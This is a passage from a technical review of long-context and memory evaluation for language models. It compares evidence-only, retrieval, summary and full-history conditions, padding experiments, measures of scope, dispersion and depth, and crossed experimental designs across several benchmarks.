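0.61 × 70.0 + 0.39 × 21.7 ≈ 51.2

The actual score was 54.4%, and the same calculation for GPT-5.6-terra gives 43.7% against an actual 40.6%. The close match is partly luck. The formula gives Claude a 48-point advantage on questions whose evidence reached it, but the measured advantage was only 7 to 18 points across the two models and two lengths. Claude must therefore have answered at least 43% of questions correctly when the search found none of the marked sentences, about twice its no-history score. Other parts of the conversation evidently reveal the same preferences, and an evidence-only condition omits those parts.

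### Requests to forget

Short texts fail on one type of question, but this failure isn't visible in the averages. The next table gives percentages, and its retrieval and summary columns use the 8,000-character limit.

| Questions | Model | No history | Evidence only | Full history | Retrieval | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to forget (30) | GPT-5.6-terra | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 40.0 |
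| Requests to forget (30) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.7 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 56.7 |
| The other five types (150) | GPT-5.6-terra | 14.7 | 54.7 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 44.0 |
| The other five types (150) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.7 | 68.7 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 48.7 |

On requests to forget, retrieval scored 16.7 points below the full history for both models. Summaries scored 33.3 points below it, no better than supplying no history. Hayashi and Shin suggest that the short texts keep the preference but lose the later request to forget it, though they did not test this. Claude also did worse with the evidence alone than with the full history, which suggests that the annotated passage did not contain everything relevant.

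The no-history scores average close to the 25% expected from guessing, but models did much better than chance on requests to forget and much worse on the rest. They presumably did well on requests to forget because the right reply ignores the preference, as a model that never saw it would. On preferences that go against a stereotype, each model got one question in 30 right, probably because the wrong replies fit the stereotype. An evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the replies contain no clues to the right answer.

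The two models' losses are also no longer equal when the requests to forget are left out. On the other 150 questions, GPT-5.6-terra scores 17.3 points lower with the full history than with evidence only, and Claude scores 21.3 points lower, so Claude's lead shrinks from 14.0 points to 10.0. This difference is six questions and could be chance. Access still doesn't explain Claude's lead, but the claim that both models lose exactly the same amount is less secure than it appears from the headline figures.

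Hayashi and Shin ran each condition once, so their intervals cover the choice of questions but not variation between runs. They examined the six types only after seeing the main results. Language models generated the users, conversations and questions, and real users may reveal their preferences less clearly. They also left out the benchmark's questions about sensitive information, because the evidence for those comes directly before the request. They claim only that the difference between retrieval and the full history was small and not significant, not that they proved the two equal. For Claude, the interval for that difference runs from 7.8 points worse to 7.8 points better.

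### MedLoCoMo: one set of questions, five delivery methods

Two studies of medical records apply the same principle to task skill. Akinrele and colleagues took their patient timelines from MedLoCoMo, a benchmark of conversations written from real hospital records, with an average of 29.5 admissions per patient. They asked four small open models the same 1,000 questions and delivered the history in five ways. The full history could fill each model's context window, while the other methods were each limited to 7,000 tokens. The first four columns show accuracy on the 714 answerable questions. The last column shows the four models' average on the 286 questions with a false premise, which a model should reject.

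| Delivery method | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | GLM-4-9B | False premise, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 56.9% | 7.0% | 52.1% | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Most recent admissions | 40.8% | 56.9% | 35.2% | 44.5% | 30.7% |
| Retrieved passages | 64.3% | 67.4% | 51.5% | 64.3% | 28.7% |
| Retrieved facts | 53.8% | 57.6% | 41.6% | 47.8% | 33.5% |
| Passages and facts | 65.8% | 66.9% | 54.1% | 65.4% | 30.9% |

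Averaged over the four models, passages and facts together beat the full history by 18 points on answerable questions, 63.1% to 44.8%. Most of that gap comes from Mistral, which produced a valid answer to only 179 of the 1,000 questions when it received the full history. Without Mistral, the gap is about four points. Qwen's 32,000-token window is shorter than the average timeline of 35,000 tokens, so its full-history input was often incomplete. Llama and GLM-4 could fit every timeline, and for them the gap was about two points. The study gives good evidence that recency is a poor way to choose what to keep, but weak evidence that retrieval beats a complete history for a model that can fit all of it.

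Accuracy under the recency condition fell as the evidence became older. GLM-4 answered 83.8% of questions correctly when the evidence was at most two admissions back, and 39.8% when it was 21 or more back. With passages and facts, it answered 59.6% of those oldest cases correctly.

The 39.8% is surprisingly high. A 7,000-token limit fits only about six average admissions, so the marked evidence for these questions should have been missing, yet the four models answered 32% to 54% of them correctly from recent admissions. Chronic conditions recur in later notes, some questions may also have had part of their evidence in recent admissions, and some answers may be guessable. A no-history condition would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one. It also had no evidence-only condition, so it can rank the delivery methods but can't show how much accuracy is still lost to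 imperfect access under the best one. The grades are also uncertain, because two model graders agreed on 78.7% of the answers and no clinician checked them.

### Myeloma records: the best method depends on length

The effect of length was clearer in real records. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) used German-language files from patients treated for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at a Munich hospital over 25 years. The team sampled 100 patients. Two oncologists independently answered each question from the patient's file, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements. This left 469 questions, ranging from whether a patient was taking a certain drug to whether they qualified for a particular therapy.

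One open model, gpt-oss-120b, answered them all using several delivery methods. *Iterative retrieval* searches repeatedly until the model judges the evidence sufficient. The *agent* plans its searches, keeps notes on what is missing and uses calculators for clinical scores. It also had a library of written instructions, such as how to tell planned treatment from treatment the patient received. The researchers gave iterative retrieval the same library in a separate run.

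| Method | All records | Longest tenth (over 541,000 characters) | Drop from shortest to longest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 71.5% | not stated | 26.5 points |
| Full history | 75.8% | 61.8% | 19.6 points |
| Iterative retrieval | 75.7% | 65.1% | 13.8 points |
| Iterative retrieval with instructions | 79.0% | about 66.6% | 17.4 points |
| Agent with instructions | 80.1% | 76.9% | 5.5 points |

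Iterative retrieval with instructions scored 1.6 points above the agent on the shortest records and about ten points below it on the longest. An evaluator with only short records would have had no reason to prefer the agent, which is the more complex method. The instructions raised iterative retrieval's score by 4.6 points on the shortest records and by a non-significant 1.5 points on the longest, so knowing how to interpret the evidence helped less when there was more evidence to gather.

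The longest tenth contains only ten patients, and long files probably belong to sicker people with more complicated treatment, so these patients differ in more than file length. Their oldest documents were probably also missing from the full-history condition, because the researchers added documents from newest to oldest until the model's window was full. The window holds about 131,000 tokens, while 541,000 characters would be 108,000 to 142,000 tokens at English ratios and usually more in German. The 61.8% therefore probably combines the loss of those documents with the difficulty of reading the rest.

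Moll and colleagues also ran the model with no record, to set a lower bound for the comparison. They did not test it with annotated evidence alone, but reviewers checked 96 of the agent's answers against the sources it cited. All 48 answers that agreed with the experts had full support. So did about half of the 48 that disagreed, which means that the agent had often cited enough evidence and drawn the wrong conclusion. Incomplete retrieval accounted for 83% of the 18 answers with no support.

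### Sufficient context

Checking whether a text supports an answer works for any delivery method and needs no extra runs of the model under test. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a delivered text as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information for a definite, plausible answer. For example, a text that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for answering which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a weekend train from Paris to Marseille.

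The definition refers only to the question and the text, so an evaluator can apply it without a reference answer. When Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, its judgements of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. An evaluator can then sort answers by whether the text was sufficient and whether the answer was right. A wrong answer suggests a failure of delivery if the text was insufficient, and of locating or inference if it was sufficient.

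Right answers from insufficient text were common. The 2024 models gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of such questions. Lucky guesses and prior knowledge account for some of these, and mistakes by the rater for others. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) uses a shorter formula that leaves these cases out:

P(correct) ≈ P(evidence sufficient) × P(correct given sufficient evidence)

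With the invented skill values from the first section and evidence delivered for 45% of questions, the shorter formula gives 0.36, while the full access formula gives 0.50. The shorter formula is safe to use only when a model rarely succeeds without the evidence.

Evidence from a long history can also be out of date, because facts change. Suppose a search returns a note from March that gives a patient's dose as 5 mg and misses the note from June that raised it to 10 mg. The March note still counts as sufficient because it contains a definite, plausible answer, and Joren and colleagues deliberately allow a sufficient text to contain a wrong answer. For facts that change, an evaluator also has to check that the model received the latest evidence.

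### Restoring the missing evidence

Sorting answers by whether the model had enough evidence compares its performance on different questions. Evidence restoration avoids this by taking a question the model got wrong, adding the missing passage and asking the same question again.

Kim and Koch tested models on short invented bookings in which the model has to report an item, a place and a time. In one version, the user names the item. In the other, the assistant offers a shuttle and the user accepts the offer by its label. A memory rule then keeps all the user's messages and the last three messages of any kind, so in the second version it keeps the acceptance but drops the offer. Qwen2.5-14B got all three values right in 3 of 64 such cases, and in 42 when the offer was restored.

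In the version where the user had named the item, the offer was unnecessary, and adding it lowered the number of correct cases from 50 to 41. Restoring the offer changes the positions of other messages as well as the evidence, and Kim and Koch say they cannot isolate the cause. If the shift in position hurt performance in both versions, the gain of 39 cases understates the value of the missing offer. A second model, Mistral-7B, failed almost every case even with the full history, so restoring the offer could reveal little about its access to the evidence.

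*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied restoration to 13 memory systems and long-context models, using 300 questions about simulated users. It first checked whether a simple embedding search could find the session that held the evidence for each question. For the system that used the same kind of search, the evidence could not be found in 21 cases, could be found but the answer was wrong in 220, and the answer was right in 59. The researchers then supplied the evidence directly for the wrong answers where the search could find it. Between 80.4% and 83.9% of these answers became correct in each of the 13 configurations.

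Long and colleagues conclude that systems fail at using evidence about ten times as often as they fail at retrieving it. This can mislead, because "within reach" means that a separate, simple search could find the right session, whether or not the tested system passed the needed sentence to the model. If an answer becomes correct once the evidence is supplied, the answering model was able to make the inference. Most of these failures therefore look like access failures, either because the passage was not in the delivered text or because the model did not locate it there. GPT-4o mini appears to have written the restored answers for all 13 configurations, which would explain why the recovery rates are nearly identical. The rates therefore show what GPT-4o mini can infer, not what each system's own model can.

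People can also trace errors by hand. For *LazyMem*, a memory system in which a model edits retrieved messages into a short text, three experts assigned each error to the first stage that failed. On LongMemEval, editing caused 13 of 15 errors with a small editing model and all seven with a larger one. Search caused none of the errors with either editor. On LoCoMo, search and the answering model each caused 24 of the 60 errors with the small editor, and the total was 62 with the larger one. The larger editor therefore reduced errors only on LongMemEval, where editing caused most of them.

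Counting the first failure has a bias, however, because when the search fails, nobody learns whether the answering model would have failed too. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) makes a related point about "reading errors", in which the right evidence arrived but the answer was still wrong. The memory system often contributes to these errors, since it could have chosen better excerpts or presented them more clearly.

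### Objections to evidence-only testing

#### Selecting the evidence is part of the task

An evidence-only prompt reveals that the passage matters. A model that receives only the remark about night shifts and the request for a morning routine hardly has to notice that they are connected. The 15.6 points in the PersonaMem-v2 study therefore reflect both this hint and the difficulty of searching a long text. The heading over the evidence can strengthen the hint, as in RealCompanion, where Behnam and colleagues labelled the evidence and the comparison text differently.

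This is a strong objection to treating the evidence-only score as pure skill, but evaluators can weaken the hint. They can supply whole sessions, so that the model still has to find the relevant remark, and use the same neutral heading everywhere. They can also add a few similar but irrelevant passages while leaving out the rest of the history. *ContextFact* (2026) supplied whole sessions, and models still did better than with the full history on every reported group of questions that involved several sessions or the order of events, so the benefit of a shorter text does not depend entirely on isolating the key sentence.

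#### Some traits have no short evidence

Annotators can't cut the evidence for a trait like conscientiousness down to a paragraph, because it shows in hundreds of small actions, whereas a car purchase may appear in one message. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in ordinary memory notes. Valid notes often rest on several interactions but cite only some of them, so a checker that reads only the cited sources may reject a true note.

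The PersonaMem-v2 results hint at the same thing. On questions about therapy background, GPT-5.6-terra scored 46.7% with either the evidence alone or the full history, but 56.7% with a summary of the whole conversation. A summary can collect clues from many places that the annotated passage leaves out. With 30 questions, the ten-point difference is three answers, so this is only an illustration. For broad traits, the no-history and full-history conditions still work, but an evidence-only score would mostly reflect the annotators' choice of examples.

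#### The effects may not add up

The difference in score between two conditions measures the contribution of retrieval, reading or inference only if each stage has the same effect whatever the others do. Suppose half of the facts survive summarising and a search finds half of those, so that 25% reach the model. Perfecting either the summaries or the search alone would raise this to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Perfecting both would raise it to 100%, a gain of 75 points, which is more than the two separate gains combined.

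Moll and colleagues found that removing the agent's planning, notes, calculators or search filters one at a time changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, yet these components and the instructions together gave the agent its ten-point lead on the longest records. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), a study of mistakes that spread through a model's memory, therefore measures the interaction between two routes as well as each route separately. Repairing both routes together removed almost all of the remaining error.

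The PersonaMem-v2 comparison depends on a similar assumption. Both models lose the same number of points when they must find the evidence in the full history, but that loss is a different share of what each could gain. With the full history, GPT-5.6-terra achieved 60% of its possible gain over no history (23.3 of 38.9 points) and Claude achieved 68% (32.7 of 48.3). If Claude had achieved only 60%, it would have scored about 50.7% and led by roughly seven points instead of eleven. On this reading, better access accounts for about a third of Claude's full-history lead. The study is too small to settle whether the 60% and the 68% really differ, so it is safer to report the scores for all the conditions than a single breakdown of the lead.

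#### Deployed systems have to do everything at once

Evidence-only scores don't measure whether a model can find the relevant evidence in a long history, such as the page of a patient's record needed for a diagnosis. *M³Exam* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with images, uses evidence sessions for its main results but acknowledges this limitation. Leading models lost accuracy when they received the whole history, and a working product needs a memory that finds the evidence by itself.

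Evidence-only results are more useful for deciding what to fix than for choosing a product. If a system scores 50% in normal use and 55% with the evidence supplied, better search can add little, and the developer needs a better model or better questions. If it scores 90% with the evidence supplied, replacing the model is probably a waste of money.

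## Changing length while holding the task fixed

The gap between the full-history and evidence-only scores combines the effects of extra length, distractors and having to pick out the evidence. To isolate the effect of length, researchers keep the question, the evidence and the right answer the same and change how much other text surrounds them.

### Padding a short problem

The simplest method is padding, in which an evaluator takes a short problem that a model can solve, inserts irrelevant text between the facts and the question, and tests the model again. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) did this with four tasks. VarSum lists 50 variables and asks for the sum of three. GSM8K has school maths problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions and HumanEval has short programming exercises. The facts always formed one block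 at the start of the input, where models find them most easily, and the filler came from the Paul Graham essays that Kamradt used.

To check that a model could locate the facts, the researchers asked it in a separate run to recite the facts and the question word for word, and counted any difference from the original as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, the same rate as without filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

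They then tried weaker kinds of filler. One was spaces, placed either between the facts and the question or before both. In another version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, but still numbered the later tokens as if it were there. The table gives the changes for Llama-3.1-8B at 30,000 tokens, in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Spaces in between | Spaces in front | Masked filler | Exact recitation with essays |
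|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 | −17.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 | −10.1 |
| MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 | −10.8 |

MMLU gives the clearest result, because recitation did not change. On GSM8K, recitation and accuracy fell by similar amounts, so trouble locating the question might explain most of the loss. Mistral-7B, the other small model, also lost accuracy on every task. Its HumanEval accuracy fell from 34.8% to zero with essay filler, while its exact recitation improved.

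In one printed example of such a failure, the problem states that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model restates all of this correctly and works out that x2 is 100, but then writes that it can't find x3 because it does not have the value of x2.

The recitation check shows that a model can copy the facts when told to, but the model may still overlook them when it answers. The check therefore proves less than "perfect retrieval" in the title suggests. On MMLU, the model was told to give only the number of the right option, so it could not restate the problem first.

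Larger models gave mixed results, and the researchers tested them only with spaces as padding. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored 100% on VarSum at every length. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K while Gemini gained 6.2, and neither lost more than four points on the other tasks. A Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was probably failing to give a valid option, which is a different fault from weaker reasoning. The Claude results also need caution because the paper prints identical rows for VarSum and HumanEval and calls the model 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another.

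### Whether the filler is neutral

Padding isolates the effect of length only if the filler has no other effect on the model. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the masking experiment with two other models and again found losses of 11 to 18 points on MMLU at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu also added a control missing from the original experiment, in which neutral text stayed visible. In a simple lookup task at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 96 to 99% when the filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) was visible, but 48 to 54% when the same filler was masked. The masking itself therefore lowered the scores, probably because it leaves a long gap in the position numbers that never occurs in training.

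Padding a prompt with spaces can also lower scores. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, and 36.0% with about 4,000 tokens of spaces.

This weakens the two conditions that Du and colleagues relied on to rule out distraction, but it does not refute them for reasoning tasks, because Liu tested visible neutral text on MMLU only up to about 4,000 tokens and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning. Liu's results for lookup are much clearer. In 126,473 trials on five small models, the attention left on the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2 to 8%. The toy calculation in the third section is consistent with this result.

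### Padding on newer models

Almost all the models in the 2025 experiments date from 2024. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports a similar decline when irrelevant text is added but the evidence and difficulty stay constant. In the most informative follow-up, *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of each problem. The whole problem came after the plays, so the model had nothing to search for. The problems were 400 olympiad-level maths questions and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

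| Model | Maths, alone | Maths, after the plays | Science, alone | Science, after the plays | Change in length of maths reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | −21% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | −32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% | −51% |

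With the plays added, accuracy on the maths fell by 2.5 to 9.8 points and every model reasoned for less time, mostly because it did less checking. The researchers studied Qwen3-32B more closely on easier maths. It first stated an answer at nearly the same point in both conditions, after 698 tokens with the plays and 797 without them, but its reasoning ended after 2,375 tokens with the plays and 3,421 without them. To test whether the plays caused this, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from almost complete reasoning and let the model continue. The reasoning ended within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no added text and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of added text.

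The losses were mainly on medium and hard problems, so a benchmark of easy questions could miss the effect. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs gave almost the same scores, so unusual subject matter was not the cause. None of the five models is a current flagship, and Gemini's small losses suggest that stronger models may lose less. Asking the models for maximum effort did not restore the length of their reasoning.

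These results mean that some of the gap between the full-history and evidence-only conditions can remain even when a model finds every relevant passage, because it checks its answer less carefully when the input is long.

### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant passages out of the long text, then answers from a new prompt containing only those passages and the question. On GSM8K with 26,250 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. With no filler, its score still rose from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a small part of the gain is unrelated to length. GPT-4o gained up to four points on two question-answering tasks from RULER.

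The method makes the model build its own evidence-only prompt by copying passages, so it works only when the model can tell which passages it needs. For the GSM8K problems, the right passage was a labelled block at the top. A remark like the one about night shifts would be much harder to pick out.

Copying can also go wrong when the long text stays in the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of a model's reasoning repeated its input on maths problems with 64,000 tokens of context. Every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, was less accurate when its reasoning repeated more of the input. Harder problems may lead models to copy more, so this does not show that copying causes the errors.

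### Scope, dispersion and depth

Two histories of the same length can pose very different problems. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, built a benchmark called LURCH to measure what else makes a long question hard. Let L be the length of the history in tokens, S the total length of the evidence, and H the distance from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Then

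scope = S / L  and  dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

*Scope* is the share of the history that is evidence. *Dispersion* is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last evidence passages, so it is 0 when the evidence is in one block. *Reasoning depth* is the number of steps in the longest chain leading to the answer, where each step needs the result of the one before.

Suppose a user asks, "Did I spend longer on days or on nights at the hospital?" Three passages of 200, 300 and 500 tokens give the dates when she started, moved to nights and left. The first begins at token 10,001 of a 100,000-token history and the last ends at token 60,500. The passages total 1,000 tokens (S) and span 50,500 (H), so scope is 1% and dispersion is 49,500/99,000, or 0.50. The model looks up the dates, works out the two periods and compares them, so the depth is 3. A fourth date would add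 a lookup without increasing the depth, because the model can look up all the dates in parallel.

Padding this history changes more than its length:

| Version of the history | Length | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.50 | 3 |
| 100,000 tokens added after the last passage | 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.25 | 3 |
| 100,000 tokens added between the first two passages | 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 3 |

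LURCH contains 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, on real documents and conversations of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. In a typical question the evidence makes up only 0.66% of the text. Qin and colleagues ran four models three times on each question and fitted a logistic regression:

expected score = σ(source + model + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first two terms account for differences in source difficulty and overall model ability. The four x values are length, scope, dispersion and depth, each on a logarithmic scale and measured in standard deviations. The coefficients are −0.21 for scope, −0.11 for length and −0.10 for depth, and the dispersion coefficient is also negative. For a question with an expected score of 0.80, one standard deviation more scope lowers the expected score to about 0.76, and one standard deviation more length lowers it to about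 0.78.

The researchers also calculated how much the predicted score differs between questions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of a property within the same source.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

All four effects are small, and their intervals overlap too much to rank them. The direction of scope's effect varied by model, with Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring 1.55 points higher on questions with more scope. Adding the three new properties to a regression that already included source, model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%. These measures leave out most of what determines whether a model answers a particular question correctly.

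Properties matter more in combination. Moving from a shorter to a longer text lowered scores by 2.0 points when the evidence was widely dispersed and by 1.1 points when it was not. Scores on the 164 questions that were moderately high on all three of scope, dispersion and depth were 5.4 points below the average for their source and model.

Depth is the least certain measure. Two models annotated the reasoning steps and agreed on the depth of only 65.6% of questions, and such errors usually make a real effect look smaller. For sources without ready-made evidence, the researchers also kept a question only if a model answered it correctly from the evidence alone all three times it tried. This probably removed many sound questions that are hard to reason about.

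### Why the two approaches can disagree

The LURCH results are associations, because Qin and colleagues compared different questions on different texts and did not change the length of any one text. A long financial report may be harder than a short one because the company is more complicated, and the regression's estimate of the effect of length would include some of that difference. The researchers recommend a follow-up that varies the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed, as padding does.

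The two designs also measure different effects of length. The regression estimates the effect of length at a fixed scope, so it compares a 50,000-token text containing 500 tokens of evidence with a 100,000-token text containing 1,000. Padding the first text to 100,000 tokens keeps the evidence at 500 tokens, which halves the scope. Scores in LURCH tend to be higher when scope is lower, so the regression predicts a smaller loss from padding than its length coefficient alone suggests. The lower scope probably offsets only part of the length effect, because halving it is a small change in data where scope varies more than a thousandfold and length only eightfold.

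Finally, the two studies cover different lengths. Du and colleagues stopped at 30,000 tokens, and much of the loss they measured appeared within the first 7,500. LURCH starts at 32,000. A model that loses most of its accuracy early and little afterwards would show a large effect in the first study and a small one in the second.

### Length-matched replacement in conversations

Replacing part of a conversation's history with neutral text of equal length is better than adding essays, which can make the conversation unrealistic. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether models do worse in conversation because of what they said earlier or because of how much they said.

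One experiment used tasks that a user reveals piece by piece over several turns. Once a conversation was complete, the researchers replayed the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. This removed the content of the replies but also shortened the history, so in a second version they repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply.

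On 264 conversations, the short replacement raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the length-matched replacement raised them by 0.068. The improvement therefore came from the content of the earlier replies, with little or none from their length. The interval for the difference between the two versions is −0.039 to 0.035, so a modest effect of length remains possible. The replies were also short, at no more than 1,000 tokens each and typically about six per conversation, so the result doesn't carry over to histories of 100,000 tokens.

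Texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and a word repeated hundreds of times is unusual input, as the experiments with spaces suggest. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Evaluators who copy the method could use ordinary text on a neutral subject and match the number of tokens instead of words.

The researchers used another control worth copying: for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, they also regenerated the final answer without editing anything. A model can give a different answer to identical input, so some conversations will improve on a second attempt by luck, especially if the researchers chose ones that had gone badly. The edited versions still scored about 0.36 higher than the regenerated ones.

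The average effects hid large differences between tasks. Across all 2,973 conversations, replacing the model's replies helped by 0.223 on tasks that involve calling software functions and hurt by 0.133 on programming, where a model presumably needs to see the code it has already written.

### Lookup and reasoning on the same biographies

Padding shows that a score falls with length, but not whether the model failed to find the facts or failed to reason from them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, separate these failures by building lookup and reasoning questions from the same material. Their benchmark, LongBioBench, fills the context with invented biographies, each giving six attributes such as a birthdate and a hobby. A lookup question requires finding attributes of two or more people. A reasoning question requires the same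 lookups and one more step, such as ranking people by age or calculating an age difference.

The context ranges from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 2,000, nearly all the models solved nearly all the tasks, except for finding any two people with a given age difference, which even strong models found difficult. Two models failed the lookup questions when they received them without the biographies.

The comparison needs some arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model retrieves both facts 80% of the time, and that the question asks which of two people is older. If the model always reasons correctly and guesses when it lacks a fact, it should score

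0.80 × 1.00 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

A score of 0.60 would then mean that most of the loss occurs after the model has found the facts. Yang and colleagues report roughly this pattern for 18 models, 15 of them open. GPT-4o and two Qwen2.5 models scored above 85% on lookup tasks, but no model exceeded 66.5% on the reasoning tasks.

Lookup scores can be a misleading upper limit for reasoning scores. Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3 scored higher on calculating age differences than on looking up two attributes, although the calculation requires a lookup. Both models located birthdates much better than other attributes. The lookup questions should therefore ask for the same kind of fact as the reasoning questions.

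The researchers also replaced the surrounding biographies with essays. With one fact to find, a Qwen model did 7.9% worse among biographies than among essays. When it had to find several facts, the gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9%. Unrelated filler therefore inflates scores most on the questions that require the most evidence.

### Crossed designs

Most evaluations vary one thing at a time, such as the model, the delivery method or the length. A *crossed design* tests every combination of these on the same questions. The table shows invented scores for two models, two delivery methods and two lengths.

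| Model | Delivery method | 25,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whole history | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| A | Retrieved passages | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| B | Whole history | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| B | Retrieved passages | 0.72 | 0.68 |

A *main effect* is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. The four scores at 25,000 tokens average 0.775 and the four at 200,000 average 0.685, so the main effect of length is −0.09. Whole histories average 0.74 and retrieved passages 0.72, so the main effect of retrieval is −0.02. Each model averages 0.73, so the main effect of the model is zero.

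An *interaction* means that the effect of one factor depends on another. With the whole history, A loses 0.24 as the text grows and B loses 0.04, an interaction of 0.20 between model and length. With retrieved passages, both models lose 0.04, so there is no interaction. A probably uses short text better than B and reads long text worse, which their equal averages don't show.

The table doesn't support a general claim that A is better than B, because B wins by 0.14 with long whole histories. A leads with retrieved passages at both lengths, but its lead of 0.04 could easily be luck, since the standard error of a difference between two scores of this size is about 0.045 with 200 questions. The evaluator would need roughly 1,000 questions to make the lead twice the standard error, or fewer if they compared the models question by question. The interaction of 0.20 is about three times its standard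 error with 200 questions, so the evaluator can report it with much more confidence.

An evaluator can safely report a single ranking across the delivery methods and lengths where the same model always leads by more than the noise. If the order changes, the evaluator should report a separate ranking for each condition.

*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests every combination of four models, two ways of shortening a text and four lengths. One way cuts the middle regardless of content. The other reverses padding by removing only irrelevant text, so the facts needed for the answer remain. The table shows accuracy on 240 questions from BABILong, a benchmark that hides short statements about people and objects in old books.

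| Model | Full text (two runs) | A quarter left, middle cut | A quarter left, facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6%, 19.6% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3%, 32.5% | 15.8% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.7%, 72.5% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1%, 93.3% | 30.8% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads Opus by about 20 points with the full text and by 22 when the facts are kept, but by only 2.5 when the middle is cut. Fewer than 1% of the texts cut to a quarter of their length in this way still contained all the facts, so both models were almost always missing some of them. An evaluator who used only that method would conclude that the two models are nearly equal. The four models rank in the same order in all eight combinations of method and length, so on this benchmark the choice of method changes the size of the lead but not the ranking.

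Removing irrelevant text raised the two weaker models' scores by 8 to 10 points and did little for the others. Arjmandi says this is because Opus and GPT-5.5 had reached their ceiling, which fits GPT-5.5 but not Opus, which gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong. On the longest version of the hardest task, Opus scored 50% with the full text and 45% with a quarter of it, a difference of one answer in 20. Its errors there probably come from combining the facts incorrectly, since removing most of the other text did not help.

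The ranking on the second benchmark, GraphWalks, is less clear. Haiku came last in every combination of method and length, but Sonnet, Opus and GPT-5.5 stayed within 4.5 points of one another, and their order changed between combinations. Both methods use identical input at full length, so the difference between a model's two full-length scores is a measure of noise. Haiku scored 58.2 in one of these runs and 53.8 in the other. This 4.4-point difference is as large as nearly all the gaps among the top three, so the results support putting Haiku last and leaving the other three unranked.

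## Psychological inference from long histories

Evidence-only prompts and padding require the relevant evidence to be marked, but a trait such as conscientiousness shows in many small signs. A low score on such a trait could mean that the model understands people poorly or that it received too few of the signs, while a high score could come from general knowledge of what people are like.

### How much history a trait needs

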